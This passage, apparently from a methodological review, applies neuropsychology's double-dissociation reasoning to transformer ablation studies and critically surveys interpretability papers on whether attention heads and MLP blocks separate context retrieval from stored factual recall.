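A single dissociation may show only that one task is easier to disrupt. Suppose the right answer's logit is normally 6 higher than its closest rival's under the copy cue and 2 higher under the table cue, so the model is accurate on both. Damage that reduces both margins by 3 leaves copying accurate and makes every table answer wrong, even if the damaged part has no special connection with the table. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a knee injury that stops someone running but not walking, because walking demands less of the knee.

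Hans-Lukas Teuber made the same point about the brain in 1955, as Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder for people to tell things apart by sight. If these patients can still tell them apart by touch, the temporal lobes might be specific to vision, or vision might be more vulnerable to that damage. Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who showed the reverse pattern.

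In 1988 Tim Shallice showed that even two opposite patterns can come from a single system. Suppose copying and table lookup depend on the same resource, but copying withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while table lookup declines steadily:

| Damage to the shared resource | Copying accuracy | Table accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Moderate | 90% | 60% |
| Severe | 10% | 30% |

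Suppose removing B does moderate damage and leaves the model better at copying than at table lookup, while removing A does severe damage and leaves it better at table lookup than at copying. A researcher who only compares the two tasks after each removal will see a double dissociation. Comparing the two removals on each task reveals the mistake, because removing A harms both tasks more than removing B does.

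Shallice's remedy was to require a cross-over, in which copying is worse without A than without B, and table lookup is worse without B than without A. A single resource cannot produce this pattern if losing more of it never improves either task. The losses of 80, 3, 4 and 75 points form a cross-over.

### Criteria for separate memory systems

Psychologists who study memory have asked for more than a dissociation before calling two memory systems separate. In 1987 David Sherry and Daniel Schacter argued that separate systems must acquire, keep or retrieve information by different rules, and that holding different information is not enough. They also proposed that separate systems evolve because of functional incompatibility, which means that the properties that suit a system to one job make it unsuitable for the other. For example, learning a habit requires keeping what many episodes have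 in common, while remembering one episode requires keeping what was particular to it.

The copy-or-table task has a similar contrast between the table, which stayed the same throughout training, and the pairs in a prompt, which hold only for that prompt. But in a transformer the incompatibility is one-sided. MLP blocks can't copy from the prompt, while attention heads can both copy and store associations, so the architecture allows the two functions to be split between them but doesn't require it.

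Schacter and Endel Tulving set out three criteria for a memory system in 1994. It should handle a whole class of tasks, whatever their content. Researchers should be able to list its properties, such as its rules and the kind of information it holds, and describe how it relates to other systems. Finally, dissociations should converge, meaning that different tasks, materials and methods all support the same division. An experiment with one copying task, one table and one kind of ablation provides only one dissociation pattern for the last criterion, and little evidence on the other two.

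### Double dissociations without separate modules

The best-known counterexample to inferring separate systems from a double dissociation comes from a small neural network that reads words. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed that damage to this network, which has no separate systems for abstract and concrete words, could produce a pattern similar to that seen in two brain-damaged patients. One patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while the other could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones.

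Bullinaria (2005) describes the design in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. The network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. Signals passed from letters to meaning and then from meaning to sound, with ten hidden units at each step. Groups of ten "clean-up" units helped the network settle on the exact meaning or sound. The network learned 40 words, and the abstract ones had fewer features of meaning.

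Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly harmed performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly harmed performance on concrete words. Both sites served both kinds of word, but concrete words relied more on clean-up because of their richer meanings, and abstract words relied more on the direct connections.

The effects of individual lesions also varied. Malharin and colleagues report that random damage at either of Plaut's sites could produce either deficit, although damage at each site usually produced one in particular. Plaut warned that this variation makes it risky to draw conclusions from single patients.

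Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network, in which letters connected directly to features of meaning and those features connected to one another. They copied each of ten trained networks ten times to make 100 simulated patients, then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage it harmed concrete words more in some patients. Damage to the connections among the features of meaning almost always harmed concrete words more.

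The opposite deficits from a single site are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers counted a patient as more impaired on one kind of word however small the difference was, so with 100 random lesions, some will fall on each side by chance. Still, the result shows how easily someone could assemble a double dissociation by picking two cases from a large collection.

Bullinaria replies that Plaut's two sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of words, so the dispute is largely about what to call a "module". Bullinaria also shows that small networks can produce spurious double dissociations, because losing one important unit can have a large and arbitrary effect. In simulations with Nick Chater, these dissociations disappeared as the networks grew. Avoiding them could take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needed.

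Even so, Bullinaria produced a cross-over in a network whose 100 hidden units served both kinds of items. The network learned 200 items that followed a rule close to copying and 20 arbitrary pairs that it had to memorise. Items were more robust to damage if they followed the rule or appeared often in training. When the arbitrary pairs appeared about 30 times as often as the other items, light damage mostly harmed the rule-following items and heavy damage mostly harmed the memorised ones. To get the cross-over, Bullinaria had to compare removing units with removing connections, at carefully chosen levels of damage.

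This closely resembles the copy-or-table task. A researcher who removes A and B by different methods, or compares frequently seen facts with unfamiliar copying prompts, could find a cross-over even if one system serves both functions.

### State-trace analysis

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that one process can produce both single and double dissociations. Their argument also applies when that process helps one task and harms the other, a possibility that Shallice's cross-over test does not rule out.

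A double dissociation can occur even if neither A nor B retrieves anything. Suppose one quantity in the model sets the balance between answers from the prompt and answers from the weights, and A and B push it in opposite directions. With the pair K 7 and the query K, removing A shifts the balance towards the weights, so the model answers 3 under both cues. Removing B shifts it towards the prompt, so the model answers 7 under both cues. Copying therefore fails without A, and table lookup fails without B.

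The model's wrong answers can help distinguish the two explanations. In the strictest version of separate functions, removing A would also make the model answer 3 under both cues. But removing B would leave the model with no digit to give under the table cue, since A adds nothing under that cue. If the model consistently answers 7 in that case, the balance explanation fits better.

State-trace analysis tests for a single process more generally. The researcher plots accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other, with one point for each experimental condition. If both tasks depend on one process, and each task's accuracy either only rises or only falls as that process gets stronger, the points must lie on a curve that always rises or always falls. Dunn and Kirsner look for a violation they call a reversed association, in which the two accuracies change in the same direction between some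 conditions and in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij explain that this pattern is enough to infer at least two processes, given the same assumption about how accuracy changes as a process gets stronger.

Applied to the example, with an intact accuracy of 98% on both tasks, the points are:

| Condition | Copying accuracy | Table accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 98% |
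| A removed | 18% | 95% |
| B removed | 94% | 23% |
| Half of A and half of B removed | 60% | 60% |

Compared with the model without A, the model without B is more accurate on one task and less accurate on the other. The intact model outperforms both damaged versions on both tasks, but by only 3 or 4 points on the task that each removal spared. If those small differences are noise, a single balance can explain the first three conditions.

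The last condition is much more informative. If A and B only shifted a single balance in opposite directions, the effects of removing half of each should roughly cancel out and leave the model near 98% on both tasks. A fall to 60% on both rules out a single process of this kind.

Finding two processes still doesn't establish that there are two memories. One process might be the balance between the sources, and the other the general strength of the signal that reaches the output. A transformer has thousands of activations, so it would be surprising if only one process affected both tasks. The analysis is therefore more useful for rejecting weak evidence than for establishing a split. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, conclude from such tests that much of the support for two kinds of reasoning process disappears under realistic assumptions.

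### What the defenders claim

Davies thinks a double dissociation supports separate modules by inference to the best explanation. Like all scientific evidence, it doesn't logically guarantee the theory that explains it. A critic therefore has to show that a rival explanation is at least as good, and not merely possible. Davies thinks many critics instead attack a rule that neuropsychologists don't use, namely that a double dissociation guarantees separate modules.

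Davies illustrates this with two patients. After surgery on his temporal lobes, HM could no longer form new long-term memories, but his short-term memory for digits was intact. KF, who had a severe head injury, could often remember only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. In the leading model of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. That model could explain HM, but it implied that KF's long-term learning should have suffered too. KF therefore gave researchers a good reason to prefer a model with a separate route into long-term memory, though other explanations remained possible.

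Davies accepts that several rival explanations can remain possible after a double dissociation. The two systems may share some modules. Both tasks may use the same two modules but depend on them to different degrees, which is close to what happened in Plaut's network. There may even be no modules, as when two patients have damage that blinds them in different parts of the visual field.

Chater agrees with the critics that double dissociation can't serve as a general principle for discovering modules. But even a single dissociation can be valuable if whole classes of models cannot reproduce it. In the copy-or-table task, if the model still gives accurate table answers without A, that is evidence against any account in which those answers must pass through A. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that the two functions are separate, and much easier to defend.

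### What changes in a transformer

Some of the difficulties of studying patients don't arise with a transformer. Neuropsychologists have to assume that HM's and KF's memories had the same organisation before they were damaged. Experimenters can remove A and B from the same model, restore it exactly and repeat the test on the same prompts. They also don't have to consider whether a stroke damaged two unrelated functions because they were close together in the brain.

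An experimenter can test any set of components, but there are too many sets to test them all. A model with 1,024 heads has more than $10^{41}$ possible sets of 20 heads. The freedom to choose also makes false positives more likely, because anyone who searches enough pairs of sets will find some with opposite effects.

Neuropsychologists usually assume that damage can remove parts of the system but not add new ones. Ablation satisfies this assumption because the remaining weights don't change, but the remaining components may still behave differently. Unnatural replacement values can impair a task that never used the ablated component. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for the ablated one, can hide a real contribution, so a drop of only 3 points in table accuracy without A doesn't prove that A normally contributes nothing.

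### Heads that score high for both functions

Researchers usually choose which heads to remove by ranking them on a score for each function. If the rankings are correlated, the two lesions remove some of the same heads. Suppose table answers depend on ten heads, each contributing 8 points of accuracy, and four of these also rank among the top copying heads. Removing the top copying heads will then lower table accuracy by 32 points, even if copying plays no part in table lookup.

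Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that this problem could change the result of an experiment. They compared induction heads, the copying heads of the running example, with function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task itself. That code can make a model perform the task without useful examples. Both kinds of heads use the prompt, so the findings don't concern stored recall, but the method applies to it. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task and then a new input, and the model had to supply the answer.

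A head's induction score was the share of its attention that went to the token an induction head should copy in a repeated random sequence. To get its function-vector score, the researchers shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples of the task, and measured how much the replacement helped the model give the right answer.

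The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no members in common in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the rest. But in most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. The two lists can therefore be strongly related even when they share no heads. This may be partly because many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them as their function-vector scores rose.

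The researchers first removed between 1% and 20% of heads according to each score. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads did. The two effects converged as they removed more heads, which could simply be because the two sets of removed heads overlapped more.

They then repeated the experiment with exclusion. When removing induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when removing function-vector heads, they spared the top 2% for induction. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. Most of the induction heads' apparent contribution had come from heads that scored high on both measures.

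The experimenters spared only the top 2% of heads by function-vector score, so when they removed 20% of heads by induction score, they still removed many with fairly high function-vector scores. Losing those extra heads would have made the induction lesion more harmful, so it can't explain why the lesion did so little harm. Self-repair might explain it, because the spared heads could have taken over some of the removed heads' function.

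The way the heads are chosen also favours function-vector heads. Their score measures an effect on answers to few-shot tasks, which is close to the outcome of the experiment, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. A fairer test would choose both sets of heads with the same kind of score.

The effect of removing heads also depended on the outcome measured. Earlier work had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did. Together with the results on few-shot tasks, this resembles a double dissociation. But in larger models, the difference between the two removals shrank on token prediction and grew on few-shot tasks, so the two effects were strongest in different models.

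If a researcher excludes every head that scores high for both copying and table lookup, the two memory functions may look separate because the experiment has ignored the heads they share. The researcher should therefore treat the shared heads as a third set and remove them separately. If removing them ruins both functions and removing either of the other sets has little effect, both functions depend mostly on the shared heads, even if the other two sets show a small double dissociation.

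### Controls for an ablation comparison

Each lesion needs to be compared with lesions of many random sets containing the same number of heads from the same layers. Function-vector heads tend to lie slightly deeper than induction heads, so removing them generally leaves fewer later components to disturb. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also removed random heads from particular layers. The spread among random sets shows how often a difference as large as the one between A and B would arise by chance.

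The tasks should be equally hard for the intact model, and equal accuracy doesn't establish this. Two tasks with margins of 6 and 2 can both have an accuracy close to 100%, but the one with the smaller margin is far more fragile. The researcher should match the margins as well and, where the training data make this possible, choose table entries and copying prompts that were similarly common in training.

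Testing at a single level of damage can also mislead, as the reversal in Bullinaria's network shows. It is better to remove a growing share of A and then of B, using the same kind of ablation, and report accuracy on both tasks at every step. These accuracies can also be shown in a state-trace plot. If the points for A and B lie on the same rising curve, one shared resource is enough to explain them.

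Finally, the prompts used to choose the heads should differ from those used to measure the damage. Otherwise some heads will be chosen because of chance effects on particular prompts, and removing them will appear to do more harm than it would on new prompts. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to find function-vector heads and 19 others to test them. For stored recall, the test should use table entries that were not used to choose B.

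## What have tests on language models found about context retrieval and stored knowledge?

Researchers have mostly studied the two memory functions by putting a false statement in the prompt, asking about it, and checking whether the model repeats the statement or gives the answer it learned in training. The first experiments of this kind found attention heads that promote one answer or the other, but later experiments found heads that promote different answers on different prompts.

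### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick made an early version of the claim in 2023. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), Yu and colleagues gave Pythia and GPT-2 models prompts that stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. The models gave the memorised answer more often when the country and the false capital were common in the training text. Yu and colleagues also observed that some attention heads promote the answer in the context and others promote the memorised one.

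Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, named these context heads and memory heads. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with the same kind of prompt, using only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement. If a prompt claims that the capital of France is Rome, "Rome" can only come from the context and "Paris" only from the weights. They measured how strongly each head's output affected the model's prediction of each answer, then took the top 5% of heads for each answer and converted their outputs into scores for words. The memory heads' outputs pointed to "Paris" much more often than the context heads' outputs did, and the reverse was true for "Rome".

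Both answers reached the last position through attention. Blocking the last position from attending to "Rome" made the stored answer more likely, while blocking it from attending to "France" in the false statement made the stored answer less likely. Recalling the stored answer therefore required attention heads too, as Geva and colleagues had found for prompts without a conflict.

In another experiment, the prompt contained both the true statement and the false one. GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it now copied "Paris" from the prompt instead of extracting it from the country's name.

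Jin and colleagues then set selected heads to zero. To choose them, they used path patching, with replacement outputs from a prompt where a meaningless token stood in for "Rome", and measured the change in P(Rome) − P(Paris) for each head. They used a similar score for the stored answer. These are the shares of stored and context answers on questions about capitals:

| Model | Intact (stored / context) | After removing heads that hinder stored answers | After removing heads that hinder context answers |
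|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% / 40.8% | 97.9% / 0.6% | 27.5% / 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% / 62.5% | 93.3% / 1.6% | 0.2% / 99.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3% / 53.7% | 98.1% / 1.2% | 1.6% / 97.4% |

Attention heads selected using facts about capitals also shifted answers about official languages, countries and continents, so their effect was not specific to one type of fact. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the share of stored answers about official languages rose from 42.2% to 74.4%.

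The experiment shows that one function survived each removal, but not that either removal damaged the other function, so it is weaker evidence of a double dissociation than it appears. LLaMA2-7B gave the stored capital 98.1% of the time after the first removal, so it didn't need the removed heads to recall capitals. GPT-J copied the false capital 99.3% of the time after the second removal, so it didn't need those heads to copy. GPT-J almost never said "Paris" after the second removal, but it might still have done so if the prompt hadn't suggested "Rome".

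### What a conflict prompt measures

A conflict prompt has two candidate answers, but the model can give only one. The result depends on which answer is stronger, so it can change even if one of the functions is unchanged.

In the copy-or-table task without a cue, the prompt contains the pair K 7, the table entry for K is 3, and the model gives whichever digit has the higher logit. For this example, we assume one head normally lowers the logit of a stored digit when the prompt contains a different one.

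| Condition | Logit of the 7 | Logit of the 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Copying weakened | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Suppressing head removed | 6 | 7 | 3 |

An experimenter who sees only the answers would classify the parts removed in the last two rows as context heads, even though the suppressing head copies nothing. The weakened copying may still be good enough for ordinary use, because a logit of 4 would win easily if K had no table entry. Jin and colleagues' ranking has the same ambiguity. It uses the difference between two probabilities, so a head that raises the probability of "Rome" can score the same as one that lowers the probability of "Paris".

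Two kinds of control prompt would distinguish these cases. One asks for a pair the model cannot have memorised, which tests copying from the prompt when no stored answer competes. The other asks for a stored fact without giving any answer in the prompt.

Fouilhé and colleagues show how much the second control matters. They tested 31 models on conflicts about six types of fact, including capitals, athletes' sports and book authors, and also measured recall without a conflict. GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors. When these models repeat a false author from the prompt, there is no stored answer for the context to override. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding facts that the model couldn't recall.

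The balance also shifts for reasons that have little to do with either function:

- Larger models gave more memorised answers. The rank correlation between size and the rate of memorised answers was 0.53 over all six types of fact, with large differences between model families.
- Further training after the main training run had inconsistent effects. It lowered the rate by 12.7 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral's Ministral-3.
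- Memorised answers were clearly more common for frequently mentioned countries in 17 of the 31 models, but the effect vanished in the largest, Qwen3-32B.
- Putting about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of context answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%. In some other models, such text lowered it by as much as 39 points.
- Rewording the question changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 points. In Qwen3-14B, a question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course" gave very different results.

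A 50-point change after an ablation is therefore hard to interpret when only one template was tested. The removed heads might retrieve an answer, or they might respond to the same features of the wording that shift the balance between context and stored knowledge in an intact model.

Fouilhé and colleagues also converted the state after each layer into word scores. In every model family, the scores for the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This shows where the preference becomes readable, but not where either answer came from, because the researchers did not change any component.

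### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep the same role when the conflict changes. They gave Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, three kinds of prompt about capitals. A clean prompt contained no false statement, a substitution conflict stated the wrong capital in one sentence, and a coherent conflict gave a longer passage with persuasive evidence for the wrong capital.

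The researchers first zeroed the attention heads, the MLP block, or both in one layer at a time. Nearly every removal made the stored answer less likely on clean prompts and more likely on coherent conflicts, while the results on substitution conflicts were mixed. Removing the MLP block made the stored answer more likely on all three kinds of prompt in only one of the 26 layers, and removing the attention heads did so in six.

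Li and colleagues then listed the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer under a substitution conflict. The table gives the change in probability when each head is removed:

| Conflict and answer | Layer 8, head 0 | Layer 15, head 6 | Layer 9, head 3 | Layer 13, head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, context answer | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Coherent, context answer | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
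| Substitution, stored answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Coherent, stored answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

Every sign reverses for the last two heads. Li and colleagues report that half of the top "context heads" became "memory heads", and they call this effect the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, or CP superposition. The labels are confusing because Jin and colleagues would call a head a memory head if removing it helps the context answer. Whichever labels are used, two of the four heads supported one answer under the first conflict and the other answer under the second.

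This result is evidence against a fixed list of context heads and memory heads, although "half" means two heads in one model on one type of fact. It is weaker evidence that a head performs two different operations. A head that only strengthens whichever answer is already ahead does the same thing each time, but removing it will have opposite effects if the stored answer leads under a substitution conflict and the context answer leads under a coherent one. An interchange intervention on the head's output could help distinguish such a head from one whose operation changes.

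Removing more heads did not always make the stored answer more likely. Under coherent conflicts, its probability was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 when the researchers removed the single most helpful head, and 0.24 when they removed the top three, but only 0.14 when they removed the top ten. Removing each of the ten individually had helped. Li and colleagues suggest that removing earlier heads changes the input to later heads, and so changes what the later heads do.

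Some heads have consistent effects. To steer the model, Li and colleagues selected heads that helped the desired answer, or at least did not harm it, on every kind of conflict. They recorded these heads' outputs in one run of the model, then added scaled copies of them in a second run. This nearly reversed the preference for the context answer even under coherent conflicts. Many but not all of the influential heads in this experiment therefore had roles that changed with the prompt.

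### Heads that retrieve without copying

Testing context retrieval and stored recall on separate prompts keeps the two answers from competing. Gema, Alex and Minervini did this in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (July 2026), using six models from three families: Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion) and OLMo-3.1 (32 billion).

Wu and colleagues had identified retrieval heads by checking whether a head attends to the same token that the model then produces. This misses heads that read one thing and write another. If the prompt links a character called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki". Gema and colleagues therefore measure what the head writes. The contribution of position $j$ to the logit of the right answer $y$ is

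$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\; u_y^{\top} W_O v_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention to that position, $W_O v_j$ is what it would write from there at full attention, and $u_y$ is the output vector for the answer. A head's score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the sentence that contains the answer, minus the average contribution of an equally long stretch elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers call the method Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS.

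They chose the heads using NoLiMa, a needle-in-a-haystack benchmark whose questions share few or no words with the relevant sentence. They ablated the top heads and tested the model on 800 other NoLiMa prompts, scoring answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct text. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top five heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.321, and ablating the top fifty lowered it to zero. Ablating fifty heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.292, and ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Scores fell to nearly zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

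To see whether the damage was specific to retrieval, the researchers tested the same ablated models on city–country pairs, 100 questions about popular facts, and simple sums. They summarised the comparison in a dissociation score:

$$\mathrm{DS}(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}.$$

$R_0$ and $R(k)$ are the NoLiMa scores before and after removing $k$ heads, and $P_0$ and $P(k)$ are the average accuracies on the other three tasks. A score of 1 means that removing the heads eliminated retrieval without reducing accuracy on the other tasks. LOCOS had a higher peak score than the other selection methods in every model. In Qwen3-8B, removing fifty heads reduced retrieval to zero and left accuracy on the other tasks near baseline, so its peak score must be close to 1.

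This is only one half of a double dissociation, because Gema and colleagues did not also remove a set of heads chosen for stored recall. They did remove the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which push towards the right answer mainly from outside the relevant sentence. They had suggested that such scores might reflect stored associations, but removing these heads harmed neither retrieval nor the other tasks. An experiment on the other half would rank components by what they write on factual questions, remove the top ones, and test both functions.

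Even in the tested half, the average can understate a loss of factual recall because one of the three control tasks is arithmetic. If the three tasks started at equal accuracy and both factual tasks lost 15%, the average would fall by only 10%. Popular facts are also likely to have large margins, which makes them hard to disrupt.

The ablation may disrupt a head less when the question is short. It replaces the head's query vector (the part that determines where the head attends) with an average, so the head spreads its attention almost evenly over the prompt. A 12-token sentence in a 3,000-token prompt then gets about 0.4% of the attention in total, while each token in a 12-token question gets about 8%. The ablated head may therefore still carry useful information about a short factual question. Asking the factual questions at the end of a long, irrelevant text would make the comparison fairer.

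NoLiMa also tests stored knowledge along with context retrieval. To work out who has been to France from a prompt that mentions the Eiffel Tower, the model needs to know where the tower is. The heads that LOCOS finds may therefore combine information from the prompt with stored knowledge. Removing fifty of these heads from Qwen3-8B also lowered accuracy on other long-context tasks, from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story. Removing the heads that LOCOS finds also harmed literal retrieval in five of the six models, though less than it harmed performance on NoLiMa.

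The list of heads depends on the ranking method. When the researchers ranked heads by how much patching each one alone restored the answer, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B and three of the top ten in Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top ten. They therefore claim that removing the LOCOS heads together matters, but not that each head is essential.

### Retrieval heads that change during generation

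Both scores average over many prompts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, instead identified retrieval heads separately for each token a model generated. They counted a head as active if the token it attended to most was in the relevant sentence and matched the token the model produced.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 attention heads were active at a time, but 238 were active at least once. The sets of active heads at consecutive tokens had an overlap of only 0.28. Their average overlap with a fixed list of the top 20 retrieval heads was 0.35, and it fell to 0.124 when the researchers extended the list to 100 heads. The researchers concluded that even a longer fixed list misses most of the active heads.

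If 13 heads are active and the list has 100, the overlap cannot exceed 13/100, or 0.13, even if the list contains all 13. A measured overlap of 0.124 means that about 12 of the 13 active heads were usually on the list. This suggests that although the active heads vary from token to token, nearly all of them come from a stable pool of about a tenth of the model's heads.

Lin and colleagues also let the model predict each token normally, masked the heads that had been active, and had it predict the token again. This nearly destroyed retrieval in Llama 3.1 8B, while masking a similar number of heads from the fixed list did much less harm. Part of this difference comes from how the heads were selected, since a head counts as active only while it attends to the right token. As the researchers masked more heads, between 4.5 and 7 heads from the top 20 became newly active on average, but they did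 not make up for the loss. Accuracy had fallen from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were masked.

These experiments don't support the hypothesis that heads swap memory functions between prompts, because they provide no evidence that an inactive head starts recalling stored knowledge. They do show that the heads a model needs for one token may be a small part of set A. An experimenter who removes only the heads with the highest averages could miss several of the heads needed for that token.

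### MLP blocks when context and memory conflict

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied the role of MLPs when a prompt contradicts stored knowledge in vision-language models, which accept both text and images. Each prompt made a false claim about a celebrity, building or artwork, then identified the subject by name or by picture and asked a question. They kept only cases where the model could recognise the subject and recall the true fact when the false claim was left out.

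Many of the models relied more on memory when the prompt showed a picture. The gap was largest for Gemma-3-12B on prompts about which country a building is in. It gave the stored answer 2.2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83.0% when it showed a picture. Gemma-3-27B had little or no gap.

In three of the models, the researchers ablated the MLP blocks at the subject's position, five layers at a time, and measured the change in

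$$M = \log P(\text{stored answer}) - \log P(\text{context answer}).$$

Ablating early or early-to-middle blocks shifted answers about pictures strongly towards the context, but had much less effect when the prompt named the subject. Earlier work, however, had found that these blocks promote stored facts for both names and pictures when the context doesn't conflict with those facts.

Either these blocks contribute less for names whenever the prompt supplies context, or something in the context reduces their contribution. To find out which, the researchers stopped the subject's position from attending to the false claim. This shifted the model strongly towards the stored answer for named subjects. When they repeated the intervention but restored the MLP outputs from the ordinary run, most of the shift disappeared, so attention to the context had mainly worked by changing the MLP outputs. For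 pictures, blocking attention had little effect. The researchers suggest that the model takes longer to recognise a picture, so the suppression comes too late.

Suppression of the stored fact better explains why restoring the MLP outputs worked than the alternative that those blocks normally carry the *context* answer. If they did, ablating them should have made the context answer much less likely for named subjects, but ablation had little effect.

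In the copy-or-table task, this corresponds to a model in which the prompt controls the table lookup:

$$S = \begin{cases} \text{empty} & \text{if the prompt pairs } Q \text{ with a digit} \\ t(Q) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Retrieval and stored recall can still happen in different places in this model, but they are not independent. Damaging the heads that detect the pair would bring back the stored digit, even if those heads neither copy the 7 nor store the 3. This is a concrete way the problem with conflict prompts can arise, because removing a head can restore a stored answer that the head was only suppressing. In real models the suppression is probably partial, and these results come from three vision-language models rather than text-only ones.

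### Swapping weights to find a stored memory

Ablating a component doesn't show whether it stores a memory or only carries the information that identifies which memory to use. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, distinguished between these possibilities by combining weights from two stages of training.

The researchers trained one-layer transformers, each with attention followed by a three-layer MLP, to memorise random sequences of 100 binary digits. Because the digits were random, a model couldn't predict a sequence by learning a general pattern. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all 100,000 sequences with new ones and trained for another 40,000 steps. The final model had memorised many of the new sequences but had forgotten the old ones.

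The researchers then restored the old MLP weights and kept the new attention weights. Without any further training, this hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance. Since the final model could not do this, the old MLP weights must have held information about those sequences. The new attention weights could still supply the input the MLP needed to retrieve it.

In a related experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier at regular intervals to identify which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was reading. Its accuracy soon exceeded 80% when it used the attention output, but stayed well below 50% when it used the MLP output. Models whose attention weights were fixed at zero failed to memorise the training sequences at all. Attention seems to identify the sequence, and the MLP uses that information to produce the next digit.

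A better-than-chance result doesn't rule out that attention holds some of the memory. The new attention weights also developed from the old ones, so they may have kept traces of the old sequences. A reverse swap, with old attention and a new MLP, would help measure this. If that hybrid also recalled the old sequences, both parts would hold some of the information. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the two sets of weights might not work together.

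This is good evidence for storage in MLP weights, although recall in these models also needs attention. The attention heads read the start of the sequence from the prompt, which any recall of a sequence requires, but they don't retrieve the answer from the prompt. The experiment includes no copying task, so it cannot show whether the same heads would also be used for context retrieval.

### Stored recall and reasoning

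In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) disabled components chosen for stored recall, but they compared recall with reasoning rather than context retrieval. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%. Disabling random components lowered each by 2%.

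The pattern is a cross-over, but each type had only 30 questions, so a drop of 15 percentage points would be four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions also contained their own answers. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model could answer this partly by context retrieval, but other reasoning questions required it to infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language. The result is therefore slight evidence for components specific to stored recall, and it doesn't show whether context retrieval would still work without them.

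### Which tests the evidence includes

The table lists the tests in the experiments described above. A dash means that these experiments do not include that test.

| Study | Necessity | Sufficiency | Transfer to other tasks or conditions | Interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Removed both sets of heads, on conflict prompts | — | Other facts and longer contexts | Patched single heads to rank them |
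| Fouilhé and colleagues | — | — | Compared behaviour over 31 models and six types of fact | — |
| Li and colleagues | Removed layers, single heads and groups | — | Three kinds of prompt | — |
| Gema and colleagues | Removed retrieval heads only | Restored answers by patching single heads, in two models | Factual recall, arithmetic and other retrieval tasks | The same single-head patches |
| Lin and colleagues | Masked active heads at each token | — | — | — |
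| Paraselli and colleagues | Ablated MLP blocks; blocked attention | — | Names and pictures | Restored MLP outputs while attention was blocked |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Trained models without working attention | Old MLP weights restored some recall | Old and new sequences | Swapped weights, not activations |
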